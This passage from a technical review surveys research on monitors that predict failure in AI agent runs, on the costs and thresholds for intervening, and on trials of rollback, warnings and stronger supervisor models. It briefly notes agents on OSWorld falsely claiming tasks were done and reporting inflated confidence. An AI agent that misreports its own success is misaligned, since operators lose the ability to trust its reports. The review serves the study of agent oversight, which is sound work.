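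With these labels, the best monitors had a PR-AUC of 0.90 on WebArena (web browsing), 0.71 on τ²-Bench (customer service), 0.53 on SkillsBench (coding) and 0.56 on TerminalBench (command-line tasks). The two language models used as judges never exceeded 0.45, but they had no training examples from which to learn what the last few steps of a failing run look like.

These scores turned out to be a poor guide to early warning. *PrefixGuard* also set thresholds that allowed false alarms on roughly 10% of successful runs and then looked at the first alarm in each failed run:

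| Benchmark | PR-AUC | Failed runs with any alarm | Failed runs with an early alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.90 | 29% | 0.7% |
| τ²-Bench | 0.71 | 98% | 19% |
| SkillsBench | 0.53 | 95% | 4% |
| TerminalBench | 0.56 | 97% | 18% |

The monitor with the best ranking score gave almost no early alarms. On the other three benchmarks it flagged nearly every failure, but usually too late to save much. PR-AUC differs between benchmarks partly because its chance level is the share of steps labelled 1, which varies from one benchmark to another.

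### How much can the run so far reveal?

A monitor may fail to warn because it is weak, or because the run so far contains no evidence of failure. *PrefixGuard* derives a limit for the second case. Let *r* be the share of all partial runs labeled 1, and let π be the share of those that contain visible evidence. The remaining 1 − π look exactly like partial runs labeled 0.

The best possible monitor ranks everything with visible evidence first, so its precision is 1 until its recall reaches π. After that it can only guess, and its precision falls towards *r* as it flags the rest. The area under this curve is

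A(π, r) = π + r(1 − π)² / (1 − πr) + [rπ(1 − π)(1 − r) / (1 − πr)²] ln(1/(πr)).

If 10% of partial runs are labeled 1 and half of those show evidence, the limit is 0.5 + 0.026 + 0.075, or about 0.60, and more training data would not raise it.

Nobody can observe π, but a monitor's score can be put into the formula to get a minimum for it. If a monitor scores 0.60 in this example, at least half of the labelled cases contain some evidence. A better monitor might find evidence in the other half too, so *PrefixGuard* warns against reading the curve as an estimate of the true π. The limit also applies only to one representation of the run. A failure that is invisible in the recorded fields might be obvious to someone who opened the file the agent had edited.

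A revised version of the work also tested five explicit rules based on the tool policies in τ²-Bench's retail tasks, for example that an agent may cancel only a pending order. Agents broke at least one rule in 19 of 94 failed runs and 21 of 265 successful ones, so the rules caught 20% of failures with an 8% false-alarm rate. This is far worse than Dubey's checks achieved on simpler tasks, even though the rules were written after reading the failed runs.

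### A small model that audits every step

In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), a different team from the two Zhang groups above, trained a monitor on labelled errors instead of outcomes. The monitor is a 7-billion-parameter language model that reads the run after every step and either lets it continue or raises an alarm and identifies the step and agent responsible.

The training data, AFTraj-2K, has about 2,300 runs by multi-agent systems on mathematics, coding and general research tasks. The team produced some of the failures by rewriting a step in a successful run, letting the agents continue, and keeping the result if the run failed. The other failures occurred naturally, and the team used language models to propose the decisive step in each and other model calls to vote on it.

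Training had two stages. In the first, the model saw pairs of partial runs, one ending just before the decisive error and one ending with it, and learned to raise an alarm only on the run that included the error. The second stage rewarded the model for naming a step close to the labeled one. Without the first stage, the model did much worse on the general research tasks.

On held-out runs from AFTraj-2K, the trained model was compared with much larger ones:

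| Model | Exact step found in failed runs | False alarms, per successful run | Exact-step F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentForesight-7B | 59.5% | 2.4% | 66.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 43.2% | 46.6 |

The advantage is mostly in fewer false alarms, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the exact step almost as often. The 2.4% false-alarm rate is probably optimistic for real use, because Zhang and colleagues removed successful runs that contained an invalid tool call or a turn that strayed from the goal. Most successful runs in *Failure as a Process* contained an error that the agent recovered from. Such runs are the most likely to cause false alarms, and the test largely leaves them out.

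The monitor's predicted step was on average 0.59 steps from the label, compared with 1.77 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This error doesn't measure detection delay, because the monitor may name any earlier step when it raises an alarm. An alarm raised ten steps late could still have an error of zero.

It's also unclear how well the model transfers. On Who&When, it identified the right step 57.7% of the time, against 38.1% for GPT-4.1. Those percentages match 15 runs out of 26 and 16 out of 42, which suggests that each score covers only the runs where that model raised an alarm. If so, the small model found the exact step in about as many runs as GPT-4.1 but raised no alarm on many more failures.

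The results on AFTraj-2K show that its failures leave evidence in the text, even though Dubey's telemetry monitor missed nearly all of them. Training on the same kind of injected error surely helped the 7B model, which may have learned to spot some signs of the rewriting as well as signs of failure.

### Uncertainty halfway through a search

All these monitors assume that something about the first part of a run predicts how it will end. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that this is barely true for one popular kind of signal.

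Li and colleagues tested five open-weight models with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters: GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2, Kimi K2.6 and two versions of Qwen3.5. The agents could search the web and read pages. They answered 200 questions from BrowseComp, which asks for facts that are hard to find online, 289 from its Chinese counterpart, and 157 from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Each model tried every question eight times. At each step the agent stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers computed four measures from its token probabilities.

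At the end of the run, stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no signal averaged more than 0.60, and at 90% of the run none reached 0.70. Combining the five signals in a classifier didn't help. Results varied somewhat between models, and Kimi K2.6 reached 0.67 at the halfway point.

Halfway through a run, an alarm on any confidence below 90 caught 96% of failures, but it flagged nearly every run. Only 64% of its alarms were correct, barely above the 62% of all runs that failed. At the end, the same threshold caught 76% of failures, and 88% of its alarms were correct.

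The good result at the end is compatible with the false success claims in OSWorld. The agent claims the task is done almost every time, so the claim does little to separate successes from failures. A confidence score can still rank runs even when it is too high. These scores were much too high, averaging 77% halfway through, while only 31% of the runs went on to succeed. Kumar and colleagues never asked their main agent for a score, so it might have been able to rank its own runs better than its claims suggest.

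Li and colleagues attribute the weak early signal to path switching. An agent may be confident about one line of search, then abandon it and find the answer another way. They identified switches by phrases such as "let me try a different approach" and found at least one in 87% of BrowseComp runs, with an average of 8.5 per run. Confidence just before the last switch was almost unrelated to the run's outcome, but five steps later the two were moderately related. For GLM-4.7, this pattern also held within the easy, medium and hard groups of questions.

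The explanation is plausible, but this test doesn't establish it. The point five steps after the last switch is always later in the run than the point one step before the switch. If confidence improved steadily as the agent gathered evidence, the same pattern would appear whether or not the switch mattered.

Another problem is that the main confidence question asked only how likely the current step was to find useful information. An agent could be sure that a search would be useful and still doubt that it would ever reach the final answer. Li and colleagues tried two other prompts that asked about the final answer. The early signal was still weak, though they tested this on only one model and two benchmarks.

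### Why the studies disagree

CURA seems to give long warnings, while *Last Step Matters* finds almost no early signal. Some comparisons in the second study help to separate the causes, since each holds the model fixed and changes either the signal or the task. All the figures are AUROCs halfway through the run:

| Change | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence to observed behaviour, on BrowseComp | GLM-4.7 | 0.560 | 0.680 |
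| Search and exam questions to TerminalBench, stated confidence | GLM-4.7 | 0.594 | 0.717 |
| Same change of tasks | Qwen3.5-122B | 0.585 | 0.781 |
| Same change of tasks | Qwen3.5-27B | 0.583 | 0.655 |

In the first row, a newer model, GLM-5.1, read the run so far and looked for patterns such as repeated failed searches. This improved the AUROC by 0.12 on the same runs. It did better than stated confidence until the last tenth of the run, when confidence overtook it. So the paper's title is too broad if read as covering every early signal. But the comparison changes both the signal and the model reading the run. Longer runs also allow more time for searches to fail by the halfway point, so length may explain some of the gain.

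Changing the task mattered about as much, with an average gain of 0.13. Li and colleagues suggest that a command can change the machine permanently, whereas an agent can abandon a web search without lasting effects. Switching was indeed rarer on TerminalBench, where they detected it in 50% of runs. Alternatively, agents may detect at the start that some command-line tasks are too hard for them. Comparing attempts at the same task would test this, but they separated tasks by difficulty only on BrowseComp.

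The rest of the disagreement comes largely from how performance is measured. Over the whole run, CURA scores 0.828 and *Last Step Matters* reports a similar 0.85. For early warning, Li and colleagues judge every run at the same relative point, while CURA counts as successful if it raises an alarm at any time before the end. Its lead times include only the failures it caught, most of which were in long runs.

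If scores were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUROC of 0.60 would mean catching about 18% of failures at a 10% false-alarm rate, and an AUROC of 0.68 would mean catching about 27%. CURA's 41% is higher, but it counts alarms at any point in the run, and a 40-step timer achieves most of that rate. *PrefixGuard*'s early alarms caught between 1% and 19% of failures, which is closer to the pessimistic result.

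Li and colleagues also excluded runs of ten steps or fewer from the halfway analysis. On OSWorld, that rule would remove about half of the successful runs and much of the difference in length that helps CURA.

The two studies use nearly the same phrases to measure opposite things. In CURA, "different approach" is evidence that a run is failing, and the rate of such remarks alone had an AUROC of 0.76 on OSWorld. In web search, the agent often finds the answer by changing approach. Even on easy BrowseComp questions, 64% of GLM-4.7's runs contained a switch. A monitor calibrated on desktop tasks would probably interrupt many of those runs just as the agent was correcting itself.

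## How the cost of intervening sets the alarm threshold

Most of the monitors described so far use a threshold that keeps false alarms below a chosen limit, often 5% or 10% of healthy runs. Those limits are mostly conventions. An operator who knows roughly what an intervention costs and how often it helps or does harm can calculate the threshold instead.

### The break-even probability

Let q be the probability that the current run will fail without intervention, and V the value of a success. Intervening has a direct cost c, such as tokens or a reviewer's time. It saves a failing run with probability r and ruins a good one with probability d. If the operator does nothing, the run is worth (1 − q)V on average. If the operator intervenes, it is worth

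qrV + (1 − q)(1 − d)V − c.

The gain from intervening is therefore qrV − (1 − q)dV − c, which is positive when

q > (dV + c) / ((r + d)V).

In an invented example with V = 100, r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, the threshold is 15/50 = 0.30 when c = 5 and 30/50 = 0.60 when c = 20. If c is above rV = 40, the threshold exceeds 1, so intervening isn't worthwhile even in a run that is certain to fail.

Some failures also do irreversible harm, such as deleting the only copy of a file. If intervening in a failing run prevents harm worth 100, even when it doesn't save the run, the gain rises by 100q and the threshold at c = 5 falls to 15/150 = 0.10.

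Content moderation is a simpler case. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) sets the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of the cost of a missed error. If the reviewer always corrects errors and never introduces any, then r = 1 and d = 0, and a review is worthwhile only when the model's answer is more than about 64% likely to be wrong.

In the formula, q must be a probability, and neither a CUSUM total nor a raw verifier score is one. An operator can convert a score by checking how often past runs with similar scores, preferably at the same stage of the run, went on to fail. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on runs of up to 50 steps and found that pooling all stages could hide overconfidence late in the run. The agents' own confidence also didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

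### From one run to a whole population

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, derive a similar condition for the overall success rate. They run an agent on the same tasks with and without a monitor. Let p be the share of runs that fail without it, r the share of those that succeed with it, and d the share of previously successful runs that now fail. The success rate changes by

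pr − (1 − p)d,

so the monitor helps only if p > d / (r + d).

This looks like the break-even formula with c = 0 and p in place of q. But r and d in the break-even formula describe what happens when someone intervenes, whereas Vasudev and colleagues count them over all runs, including those in which the monitor raised no alarm.

In the invented example, intervening in every run would raise the success rate only if more than 0.1/0.5 = 20% of runs failed. If a monitor instead triggers the same intervention in 60% of failing runs and 5% of good ones, the population rates become r = 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 and d = 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the monitor helps if more than about 2% of runs fail. A selective monitor can therefore make a fairly disruptive intervention worthwhile, but not always. In one pilot, Vasudev and colleagues estimated r at about 12% and d at about 56%, so more than 82% of runs would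 have to fail for the intervention to help.

The population condition also leaves out direct costs and harm. A monitor could raise the success rate by one point and still cost more than the extra successes are worth.

### When equal risk calls for different actions

A single threshold on q works if r, d and c are the same for every run. *Calibration Is Not Control* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026, a different team from the Zhang groups above) describes a case where they differ. Two runs each have an 82% chance of failing, but an expert could rescue the first, while the second can no longer be saved. The best response is to call the expert for the first and abandon the second.

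Zhang and colleagues measured how common this is by replaying runs in ALFWorld, a simulated household environment, up to a chosen point. They then compared the results of letting the agent continue from there, handing over to an expert program, and quitting. Among points with a failure score above 0.7, handing over was the best action at 46% and quitting at 48%.

Recalibrating one confidence score cut its calibration error from 0.463 to 0.006 but didn't improve decisions, because recalibration changes the scores without changing which runs rank above others. Training the same kind of predictor to estimate the value of intervening instead of the chance of failure did improve decisions, reducing the average loss relative to the best action from 0.51 to 0.09.

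That comparison used an idealised expert, so it probably overstates the benefit we would see with an ordinary intervention. The benefit was small on two reasoning benchmarks. But in a live test on 300 new tasks, where GPT-5.4 could take over from a weaker agent, a controller trained on intervention outcomes handed over less often than one triggered by failure risk (35% of runs against 48%) and succeeded more often (45% against 37%).

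### When waiting is better than acting

The break-even formula compares acting now with never acting. A monitor can also wait for another step, which brings more evidence but may let the failure get worse.

Suppose q is 0.35 in the invented example with c = 5, and the next step will produce a warning sign in 80% of failing runs and 20% of good ones. Intervening now gains 50 × 0.35 − 15 = 2.5. If the operator waits and the sign appears, q rises to 0.68 and the operator should intervene. If it doesn't appear, q falls to 0.12 and the operator should let the run continue. Waiting gains 7.85 on average, about three times as much as intervening now.

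This assumes the delay does no damage. If waiting lowers the chance of saving a failing run from 0.4 to about 0.21, the advantage disappears. It also disappears if the agent's next action could do irreversible harm worth 100, since the expected loss from waiting would be 35.

Waiting is useful only when the new evidence could change the decision. If q were already 0.9, the operator would intervene whether or not the sign appeared, so there would be no reason to wait for it.

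Shiryaev's rule makes the same trade-off by minimising the probability of a false alarm plus k times the expected delay, so one unit of delay counts as much as k false alarms. Let q be the probability that the run is already failing, and λ the rate at which healthy runs start to fail. Over a short interval, waiting adds kq per unit of time to the delay term, because delay counts only if the run is already failing. It also reduces the probability of a false alarm by λ(1 − q) per unit of time, because the failure may begin in that interval. The two effects are equal when q = λ/(k + λ).

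The best threshold is higher than this break-even point, because the calculation ignores what the monitor will learn while it waits. Liang computed the best threshold for a signal that arrives continuously, with λ = 0.05:

| Cost per unit of delay, k | Break-even probability | Best alarm threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.174 |
| 1 | 0.048 | 0.071 |
| 2 | 0.024 | 0.030 |
| 5 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

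The best alarm threshold is nearly twice the break-even point when delay does little harm, but almost equal to it when delay does a lot of harm, so in that case the monitor should act as soon as intervening breaks even.

Many alarms come too late for this trade-off to matter. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) restarted simulated robots from saved points in 66 failed attempts. In 34 of those attempts, continuing or running a scripted recovery from at least one of the points had an estimated success rate of at least 50%. The last such point came at a median of step 64 out of 220. One of the monitors tested caught 88% of the failures, but its average alarm came at step 133.

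### Thresholds for different responses

An operator can usually respond in several ways, each with its own threshold. The table uses invented values, with V = 100. A full stop can't save a failing run and always ruins a good one, but here it avoids 10 units of further expense, so its direct cost is −10.

| Response | r | d | c | Beats doing nothing when q exceeds | Best of the four when q is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
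| Warning message | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0 | 0.17 | 0.17 to 0.36 |
| Rollback and retry | 0.30 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 | 0.36 to 0.61 |
| Human review | 0.70 | 0.01 | 30 | 0.44 | above 0.61 |
| Full stop | 0 | 1 | −10 | 0.90 | never |

The last column compares the gains from all four responses. At q = 0.5, for example, a review is better than doing nothing (a gain of 4.5), but a rollback is better still (a gain of 8).

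Stopping the run completely is never the best response here because the other responses can still save it. That changes if a failing run would do irreversible harm, valued at 100, before a reviewer could respond, and only stopping would prevent that harm. Stopping then beats doing nothing when q is above 0.45 and is the best response when q is above about 0.49. Stopping is also the right response when r is close to zero for every other response, as in the runs that Zhang and colleagues found were best abandoned.

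The values for a particular agent may be quite different. For instance, even a warning message can distract an agent that was doing well.

Stopping a run and starting again has its own arithmetic, since a false alarm costs a second attempt instead of the whole success. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues calculate the highest false-alarm rate at which this is worthwhile:

f* = [p / (1 − p)] × (average saving per failing run) / (extra cost of a false alarm).

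They measure costs in resets and set the cost of an ordinary successful attempt at 0.1 resets. A complete failed attempt then costs about 0.23 resets, while a false alarm costs about 1.2, including the new attempt. With 13.7% of attempts failing, even a monitor that recognised every failure at the first step would save more than it cost only if it raised false alarms on less than about 3% of good attempts. For the monitor whose alarms came at step 133 on average, the limit was 1.0%, and its actual false alarm rate was 7.3%.

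No monitor in these main tests clearly reduced cost compared with never intervening. When Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues chose thresholds to minimise cost, five of eight setups raised no alarms on the test attempts. Triggering the scripted recovery instead of a restart cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but still did not show a benefit. These results depend heavily on the low cost of failure in the simulation, where every failure was a timeout. The risk of a robot breaking something would justify many more false alarms.

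Interventions can also trigger one another, because the disruption from one can look like a new failure. In simulations for *When the Governor Becomes the Disturbance* (2026), a controller whose interventions carried a cost could do worse than no controller. Making it back off after intervening improved the success rate more than a fixed schedule with about the same number of interventions did. The threshold should therefore probably rise for a while after each intervention.

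### How rare failures change the calculation

Suppose a monitor catches 60% of failing runs and raises a false alarm on 5% of good ones. If 100 out of 1,000 runs fail, the monitor raises 60 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so 57% of its alarms are correct. If only 10 runs fail, it raises 6 correct alarms and about 50 false ones, so 11% are correct.

In the first example, with r = 0.4 and d = 0.1, alarms that are right 57% of the time on average justify intervening at c = 5, where the threshold is 0.30, but not quite at c = 20, where it is 0.60. Alarms that are right 11% of the time don't justify intervening at either value of c. To keep at least 30% of alarms right at the same recall, the monitor could interrupt up to 15.6% of good runs when 10% of runs fail, but only 1.4% when 1% fail. A false-alarm limit that suits an unreliable agent can therefore be about ten times too loose for a reliable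 one.

The share of alarms that are correct is an average over strong and weak alarms. Alarms that barely cross the threshold are correct less often than strong ones, and they determine whether the threshold is too low. If only 15% of them are correct, the operator should raise the threshold, even though the average looks fine.

Probabilities learned from a benchmark are also distorted when the base rate of failure is different in deployment. Suppose half the runs in a classifier's training data failed, and it gives the current run an 80% chance of failure, or odds of 4 to 1. If only 5% of real runs fail, the correct odds are 4 × 0.05/0.95 = 0.21, which is a probability of 17%. This correction assumes that failing runs look the same in deployment as they did on the benchmark, and that good runs do too.

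### Limited reviewer time

Reviewers also have limited time. If each review takes 15 minutes, checking the 105 alarms per 1,000 runs in the example with 10% failures would take about 26 hours. With 1% failures, reviewers would spend about 14 hours finding six failing runs.

When reviewers are fully occupied, reviewing one run means not reviewing another, so the cost of a review should include the value of the review it displaces. If the displaced review would have gained 10, the threshold for human review in the table of responses rises from 0.44 to (1 + 40)/71 = 0.58.

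Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, propose ranking work for review by

(risk of error × ease of repair × impact) / cost of review.

The test used 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of them made wrong on purpose, with capacity to review 144. Ranking by risk alone filled the review queue almost entirely with wrong answers, but only about 43 of these had a clear correction in the available evidence. The new ranking raised that number to about 102.

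The design of the test accounts for part of this improvement. Park and colleagues created the types of error themselves and assigned their ease-of-repair scores by hand. They used no human reviewers and gave every review the same cost. The new ranking also left more of the severe errors unreviewed, because many were hard to repair. If a reviewer can block a dangerous answer without repairing it, this ranking could be worse than ranking by risk.

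Park and colleagues rank answers that already exist, whereas a live monitor must decide about each run before the next one arrives. An operator can use past runs to choose a threshold that keeps the expected number of alarms within the reviewers' capacity, perhaps leaving some time free for an urgent case. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) limits how many questions the agent can ask the user. A review step approves, replaces or blocks each question, taking into account how many the agent has left.

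Another way to save money is to use an expensive model before involving a person. *Who Drifted* (2026) does this when checking whether an evaluation system has changed over time. A cheap judge scores every item. A second judge, which costs eight times as much, becomes more likely to score an item too as evidence of a change approaches the alarm threshold. If the expensive judge scored 10% of items, the total cost would be 22.5% of using it on everything.

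Agents don't yet seem reliable at making these decisions themselves. *EcoAgent-Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.4 questions that required an expensive research tool. As the budget rose from too little for that tool to about twice what was needed, the model's use of it rose only from 0% to 2.6% of runs. By contrast, a Gemini model with the largest budget used the expensive tool in 19.4% of runs on questions that cheap evidence could answer.

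## Trials of intervening in a run after an alarm

The break-even formula needs a recovery rate and a disruption rate. To measure them, researchers have to intervene in real runs and compare the results with those of runs left alone. The results of the few trials that have done this range from a large loss to a large gain.

### An accurate critic that lowered success

Vasudev and colleagues trained a critic, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, to predict at each step whether a run would fail. It had an AUROC of 0.94 on held-out tasks. They then used it to interrupt three agents whenever the predicted chance of failure was above 60%. In the rollback condition, the system undid the agent's latest action and the agent tried again. In the warning condition, the action went ahead, but the agent received a message with the critic's prediction of failure and a request to reconsider. Each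 run allowed up to 15 actions and three interventions.

The benchmarks were HotpotQA, GAIA (harder questions that need web access and other tools) and the household tasks of ALFWorld. The table shows the share of tasks solved when the critic's raw probabilities triggered the interventions:

| Benchmark | Agent | No intervention | Rollback | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 53.3% | 51.3% |
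| HotpotQA | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 67.3% |
| HotpotQA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.0% | 34.7% |
| GAIA | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| GAIA | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 23.3% | 23.3% |
| GAIA | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 13.3% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 8.6% |
| ALFWorld | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 15.3% |
| ALFWorld | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

Rollback lowered MiniMax's score on HotpotQA by 26 percentage points, and the warning lowered it by 29. The largest gain was 2.8 points, for Qwen on ALFWorld. Recalibrating the critic's probabilities didn't change the overall pattern.

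The critic did so much damage despite its high AUROC partly because it intervened far too often. MiniMax received about 2.8 interventions per task, close to the limit of three, even though it could solve most HotpotQA tasks by itself. The AUROC may also be less reliable than it appears, because the 1,372 test cases are steps from only 21 tasks, and all the steps of a run share the same outcome label.

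Using the critic to choose when to intervene worked little better than intervening at random. On HotpotQA, Qwen solved 51% of tasks with the recalibrated critic and 49% with the same number of random interventions. Vasudev and colleagues also tried six alarm thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9, and none matched the 57% that Qwen achieved without interventions.

### Harm in the first two steps

All the disruptions that Vasudev and colleagues found were on tasks the agent had solved at step 0 or step 1 when left alone. In one example, the agent already knew which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. The critic intervened at step 0, so the agent started a search, and the search triggered another intervention. The agent ran out of steps without answering.

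This kind of cascade probably explains most of MiniMax's loss. On HotpotQA, MiniMax gave no answer in 3.3% of runs without interventions and 46.1% of runs with them.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend blocking interventions before step 2, which they say recovers 2–3 points. But a similar rule, allowing only late interventions, removed the benefit in their ALFWorld tests. Qwen solved 4.3% of tasks with rollback and 5.8% with the warning, compared with 5.8% when left alone. Waiting therefore seems sensible for questions that an agent can often answer at once, but it may not suit longer tasks.

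### How much is just variation between runs?

An agent often gets different results when it attempts the same task twice. Some failures would therefore become successes on a second run, and vice versa, even if nobody intervened. Vasudev and colleagues averaged over two or three repetitions, but they didn't compare pairs of runs without interventions. Their counts of recoveries and disruptions include this ordinary variation.

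Other results from Vasudev and colleagues allow a rough estimate of how often the outcome changes between ordinary attempts. Always picking the better of two attempts would raise Qwen's success on HotpotQA from 57% to 68%. If both are ordinary attempts, the first fails and the second succeeds on 11% of tasks, and by symmetry the reverse happens on another 11%. In one set of 100 tasks, the researchers counted 7 recoveries and 11 disruptions, so ordinary variation could explain all the disruptions. A smaller analysis in the same paper puts the gain from picking the better attempt at 5.3 points, in which case variation would explain about half of the disruptions.

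The change in the overall success rate is more reliable because chance recoveries and chance disruptions cancel out on average. MiniMax's loss is also much too large to be due to chance. Across repetitions, it solved 61–69% of HotpotQA tasks without interventions and 35–40% with rollback.

But the variation does affect the threshold d/(r + d). If an intervention has no effect, recoveries and disruptions are equally common, so pr = (1 − p)d and the threshold equals *p*. A useless intervention would therefore produce a threshold close to the agent's actual failure rate.

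### The pilot test on ALFWorld

Vasudev and colleagues propose running a pilot of 50–100 tasks before deploying a monitor. In the pilot mentioned earlier, which covered 50 ALFWorld tasks, *r* was about 12%, *d* was about 56% and the threshold was 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the time, which was above the threshold, so interventions were expected to help. Rollback improved success by 4.7 points in the pilot, consistent with that prediction.

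That agreement was guaranteed, because *r* and *d* came from the same runs as the gain. Putting them into the formula gives 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.045, or 4.5 points, and the small difference is rounding. The real test was the full evaluation on 202 tasks, where rollback gained 2.1 points and the warning 2.8. (One sentence in the paper appears to credit rollback with 4.7 points in the full evaluation, but that figure belongs to the pilot.)

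The pilot also had only 16 successful runs (10.7% of 150, from 50 tasks repeated three times) from which to estimate *d*, so *d* would be about 9 out of 16, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 80%. The recovery rate is uncertain too. If it were 7% instead of 12%, which is consistent with the pilot data, the threshold would rise to 89% and the test would be inconclusive.

The 2.8-point gain had a one-sided p-value of 0.014. Vasudev and colleagues describe a correction that, with four intervention conditions, requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.0125. The gain falls just short of significance unless 0.014 is already corrected. They treat it as directional evidence, which seems right. The evidence that interventions can do serious harm is much stronger.

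### What a perfect predictor would gain

Vasudev and colleagues also estimated the effect of a perfect critic, which would intervene only in runs that would otherwise fail. On HotpotQA, rollback would then raise success by 4.0 to 7.7 points, depending on the agent. They conclude that better prediction can bring only small gains.

However, a perfect predictor could help considerably more if the response to its alarms were better. Picking the better of two attempts with perfect knowledge, which is equivalent to retrying every failed task once, would raise the success rate by 6.7 to 11.0 points. For all three agents, rollback therefore rescued fewer failing runs than a fresh attempt would have.

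### Dubey's repair trial

Dubey compared several responses and included a control for luck. The trial used 55 runs with wrong answers. The deterministic checks described earlier flagged these runs, so the trial doesn't test the CUSUM monitor. The system returned each run to the last step where the agent had gathered facts, and the agent continued from there. The control was plain resampling, in which the agent tried again from the same point with no new information. Dubey repeated each condition three times. The main results were:

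| What the agent received after the rollback | Failures recovered | p-value against plain resampling |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (plain resampling) | 16% | |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 0.0005 |
| A general instruction to check its work | 36% | 0.035 |
| The check's finding, including the values | 36% | 0.019 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |

Dubey made five comparisons with plain resampling, and only the result for naming the check survives a Bonferroni correction. Naming the check and giving a general instruction differ by only about five runs, which is too few to show that naming the check works better. The agent recovered no more often with the message with values than with the general instruction, even though the message with values contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases.

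Across all 120 runs that produced these failures, naming the check raised the success rate from 52% to 73%. It recovered 25 failures and broke no correct runs, because the checks hadn't flagged any. Plain resampling would have recovered about nine of the failures and raised success to about 59%. So roughly a third of the 21-point gain came from trying again, and the rest from the message.

### Why the two trials disagree

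The two trials differ in almost every respect:

| | Vasudev and colleagues | Dubey |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | A prediction during the run | A failed check on the agent's answer |
| Correct runs interrupted | Many | None |
| Action | Undo the latest action, or let it stand and add a warning | Return to the last fact-gathering step and redo the rest |
| Information for the agent | The run will probably fail | Which check failed |
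| Tasks | Open questions and simulated household tasks | Tasks with totals that a program can recompute |
| Control | Runs without interventions | Runs resampled from the same point |

The lack of false alarms explains why Dubey's repairs did no harm, but not why they recovered so many runs. Even if the critic had intervened only in failing runs, its rollbacks would have fixed only 18% of Qwen's failures on HotpotQA (7.7 of 43 percentage points). That is about the same as the 16% that Dubey recovered by plain resampling. Telling an agent that it will probably fail may therefore add little to the benefit of another try, but the tasks are too different for this comparison to be conclusive.

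The failures Dubey studied were probably easier to repair. Many were arithmetic mistakes, where the agent already had the right numbers and only needed to add them up again. An agent that has a fact wrong about a historical figure may repeat the mistake on every retry, and usually no simple check can identify the error.

Dubey's results were weaker when alarms came during the run. In a separate test of 25 runs with injected faults, the monitor raised 21 alarms, each followed by a repair attempt. Retrying fixed only one of the five types of fault, a change of goal, and did so in four of five runs. When a tool was broken, the retry got the same broken result. The alarms still shortened runs caught in a loop, which ended after 10 steps instead of 30.

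### Calling in a stronger model

Another response is to get help from a more capable model. Kumar and colleagues tried this on 70 of the 71 OSWorld tasks that their agent had failed. They reran the tasks in two ways:

- **A new planner.** Claude Opus 5 wrote the plan from the start, and the original model carried it out.
- **A supervisor on call.** The original agent worked as before with CURA watching it. If CURA raised an alarm, Claude Opus 5 read the plan and the recent steps, then added a correction or ordered a new plan. It could do this at most twice.

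Each approach recovered 23 failures, but CURA called the supervisor in only 38 of the 70 reruns. Seventeen of the recovered tasks were the same for both approaches, and each recovered six that the other didn't. Stepping in during the run apparently helped with some problems that a better initial plan didn't solve.

It's hard to say how much of this was due to Claude Opus 5. Kumar and colleagues note that 13 of the changed outcomes in each group are consistent with variation between runs. Neither group shows how many failures the original agent would have recovered by simply trying again. Some of the 23 recoveries with the supervisor may have come from the 32 reruns where CURA raised no alarm. Kumar and colleagues didn't test a supervisor that stepped in at random times, so the trial doesn't show that CURA's timing mattered.

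In the headline results, the number of solved tasks rises from 290 to 305 out of 361. The 23 recoveries alone would raise it to 313, which the paper reports only for a system that knows in advance which runs will fail. A real system also responds to false alarms. CURA flagged 46 of the 290 successful runs, and when Kumar and colleagues reran those tasks with the supervisor on call, 38 succeeded again and eight failed. The total is therefore 290 + 23 − 8 = 305. The supervisor never stepped in during two of the eight failed reruns, so it probably caused fewer than eight losses.

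The figure of 305 is probably still too high for deployment. All 70 failures got a second run, which gave each another chance to succeed by luck. But the 244 successful runs that CURA hadn't flagged kept their original results, so none could fail by bad luck. If 3% of those had failed on a rerun, the system would have lost another seven tasks, about half of its 15-task gain.

### Reflecting during the run or retrying afterwards

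Li and colleagues compared intervening during a run with waiting until the end. They tested two published methods that rely on the agent's stated confidence. With AUQ, an agent whose confidence falls below 80 pauses to reflect and make a new plan. With BrowseConf-Neg, the agent finishes the task first. If its final confidence is below 90, it starts over with a message that its previous answer was probably wrong. It can make up to ten attempts.

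The comparison of retrying and reflection used two models on BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart and Humanity's Last Exam. For a fair comparison, the step counts included every step, even those spent on reflection and on abandoned attempts. Retrying was more accurate than reflection for a similar number of steps in all six combinations of model and benchmark, and its accuracy kept rising as the number of allowed attempts increased.

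Stated confidence predicted the outcome poorly until the end of the run, which probably explains part of this. Prompting agents to reflect mid-run therefore interrupts many that would have succeeded. Li and colleagues also argue that the prompt is largely redundant, because these agents already change direction often without being told to.

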